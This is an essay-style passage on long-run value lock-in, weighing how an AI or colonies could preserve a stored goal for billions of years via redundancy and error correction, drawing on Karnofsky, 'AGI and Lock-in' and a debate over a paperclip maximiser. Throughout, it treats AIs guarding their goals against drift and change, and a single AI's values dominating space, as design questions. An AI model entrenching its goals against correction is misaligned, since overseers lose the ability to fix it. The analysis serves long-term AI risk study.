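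Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in "most important century"* that technology could remove most historical causes of instability, including ageing, generational change and natural events, but might not remove competition between societies. If competition continued, the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings could end up filling most of the galaxy. But competition might stop if one power gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers divided the galaxy between them, or if settlements were easier to defend than to attack. Finnveden agrees that rivalry could prevent lock-in, but thinks rivals might also create a stable compromise institution. By the strict definition of goal integrity, every party that gave up its original goal for the compromise would have lost goal integrity.

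If colonies can't reach or communicate with each other, a changed colony can't displace the rest. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that colonies with stable values will stay faithful to the original without contact. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will leave only a few dozen nearby galaxies within reach, so a power that controlled them all would never meet an outsider again.

Isolation also prevents repair. Sandberg suggests in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if one civilisation crashed, backup civilisations could resettle its part of space, but they would have to be close enough to travel there. Even then, a colony that has adopted a new goal without crashing might be thriving and would presumably resist replacement.

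Suppose a million isolated colonies each have a hazard of 10⁻⁸ per year of losing their stored goal. After a billion years, each colony has a one in 22,000 chance of still having it, so about 45 colonies should keep it if they fail independently. But if the whole hazard comes from one flaw that they all share, there is a one in 22,000 chance that all million keep the goal, and otherwise none do. Differences in design therefore matter more than distance if the founders want the goal to survive somewhere.

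### What the disagreements rest on

The dispute over whether a paperclip maximiser's values could drift comes from *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, an online discussion of whether a universe containing only such an AI would be better than one with no life. One participant thought the AI might eventually become more like a person. Its parts would spread so far apart that they would need some independence, and mutations would change their values over time. The AI would try to prevent this, but might accept some drift in return for faster production.

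Another participant replied that properly stored data doesn't mutate, because hashes and backups can preserve the original values indefinitely with few resources. Values could therefore drift "only as a result of bad decisions", which a superintelligence that wanted paperclips would take care to avoid. The participant assumed that preserving the record preserves the values the AI acts on, and that no failure will destroy every backup. If both assumptions hold, self-modification is the largest hazard, and the values will last only if the AI almost never decides badly.

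A similar argument in the discussion was that an AI that doesn't want C will never move from A to B if B leads to C. This is correct for an AI that foresees C, but an imperfect optimiser might accept B because C is too far in the future to count for much, or because it doesn't know that B leads to C.

Someone then objected that the AI might not have developed cryptography because it had wrongly decided that making paperclips was a better use of its time. The writer gwern answered that cryptography was "a bit of a red herring", since it protects against adversaries and the universe looks empty. Error correction would be enough, and nearly any advanced agent would develop it because advanced computers need it. Hard drives and DVDs already use it, and the genetic code has similar redundancy.

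Gwern's answer is sound if there are no adversaries, but a replicator could produce its own. Another participant suggested that in a population of self-copying paperclip factories, some pieces of information might become better at copying themselves than at making paperclips. The participant called these "basically cancer" and noted that the rest of the system might crush them. If it didn't, the AI would need protection against tampering even in an otherwise empty universe.

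*AGI and Lock-in* claims that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy widely spread copies. This assumes that ordinary damage is local and that the institution will keep repairing it. Self-modification could still be the largest hazard under this claim, because "intelligent action" includes the institution's own actions. Finnveden said in the discussion that if an AI's goal were cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, storing the goal file with enough redundancy would preserve it. Most of the essay's chapter on drift would then be unnecessary, but Finnveden mostly had in mind AIs without such a separation.

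The essay's strongest critics argue that error correction works at the wrong level. An error in a memory system is exactly defined as a bit that differs from what was stored. It is much less clear what counts as an error in a mind's concepts and plans, and correcting every bit doesn't help to find one. They also argue that an AI would need many circuits to track all the effects of one circuit, so it could never monitor itself completely. Checking also takes time, during which a small effect could spread into the outside world and grow.

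The critics assume that a goal exists in how a whole system interacts with the world, not in any record that a program could compare with an original. This is plausible for learned values. But monitoring can be incomplete without the hazard being large, because an AI wouldn't have to track every effect of every circuit to catch the changes that threaten its goal. One opponent of the critics argued that a well-designed AI would foresee the danger and build a successor that resisted it. That reply assumes the AI can judge the successor's long-term behaviour, which the critics doubt. Neither side has estimated how often undetected changes of this kind would end a goal. For a goal to have a 99% chance of surviving a billion years, the rate would have to be less than once in 100 billion years.
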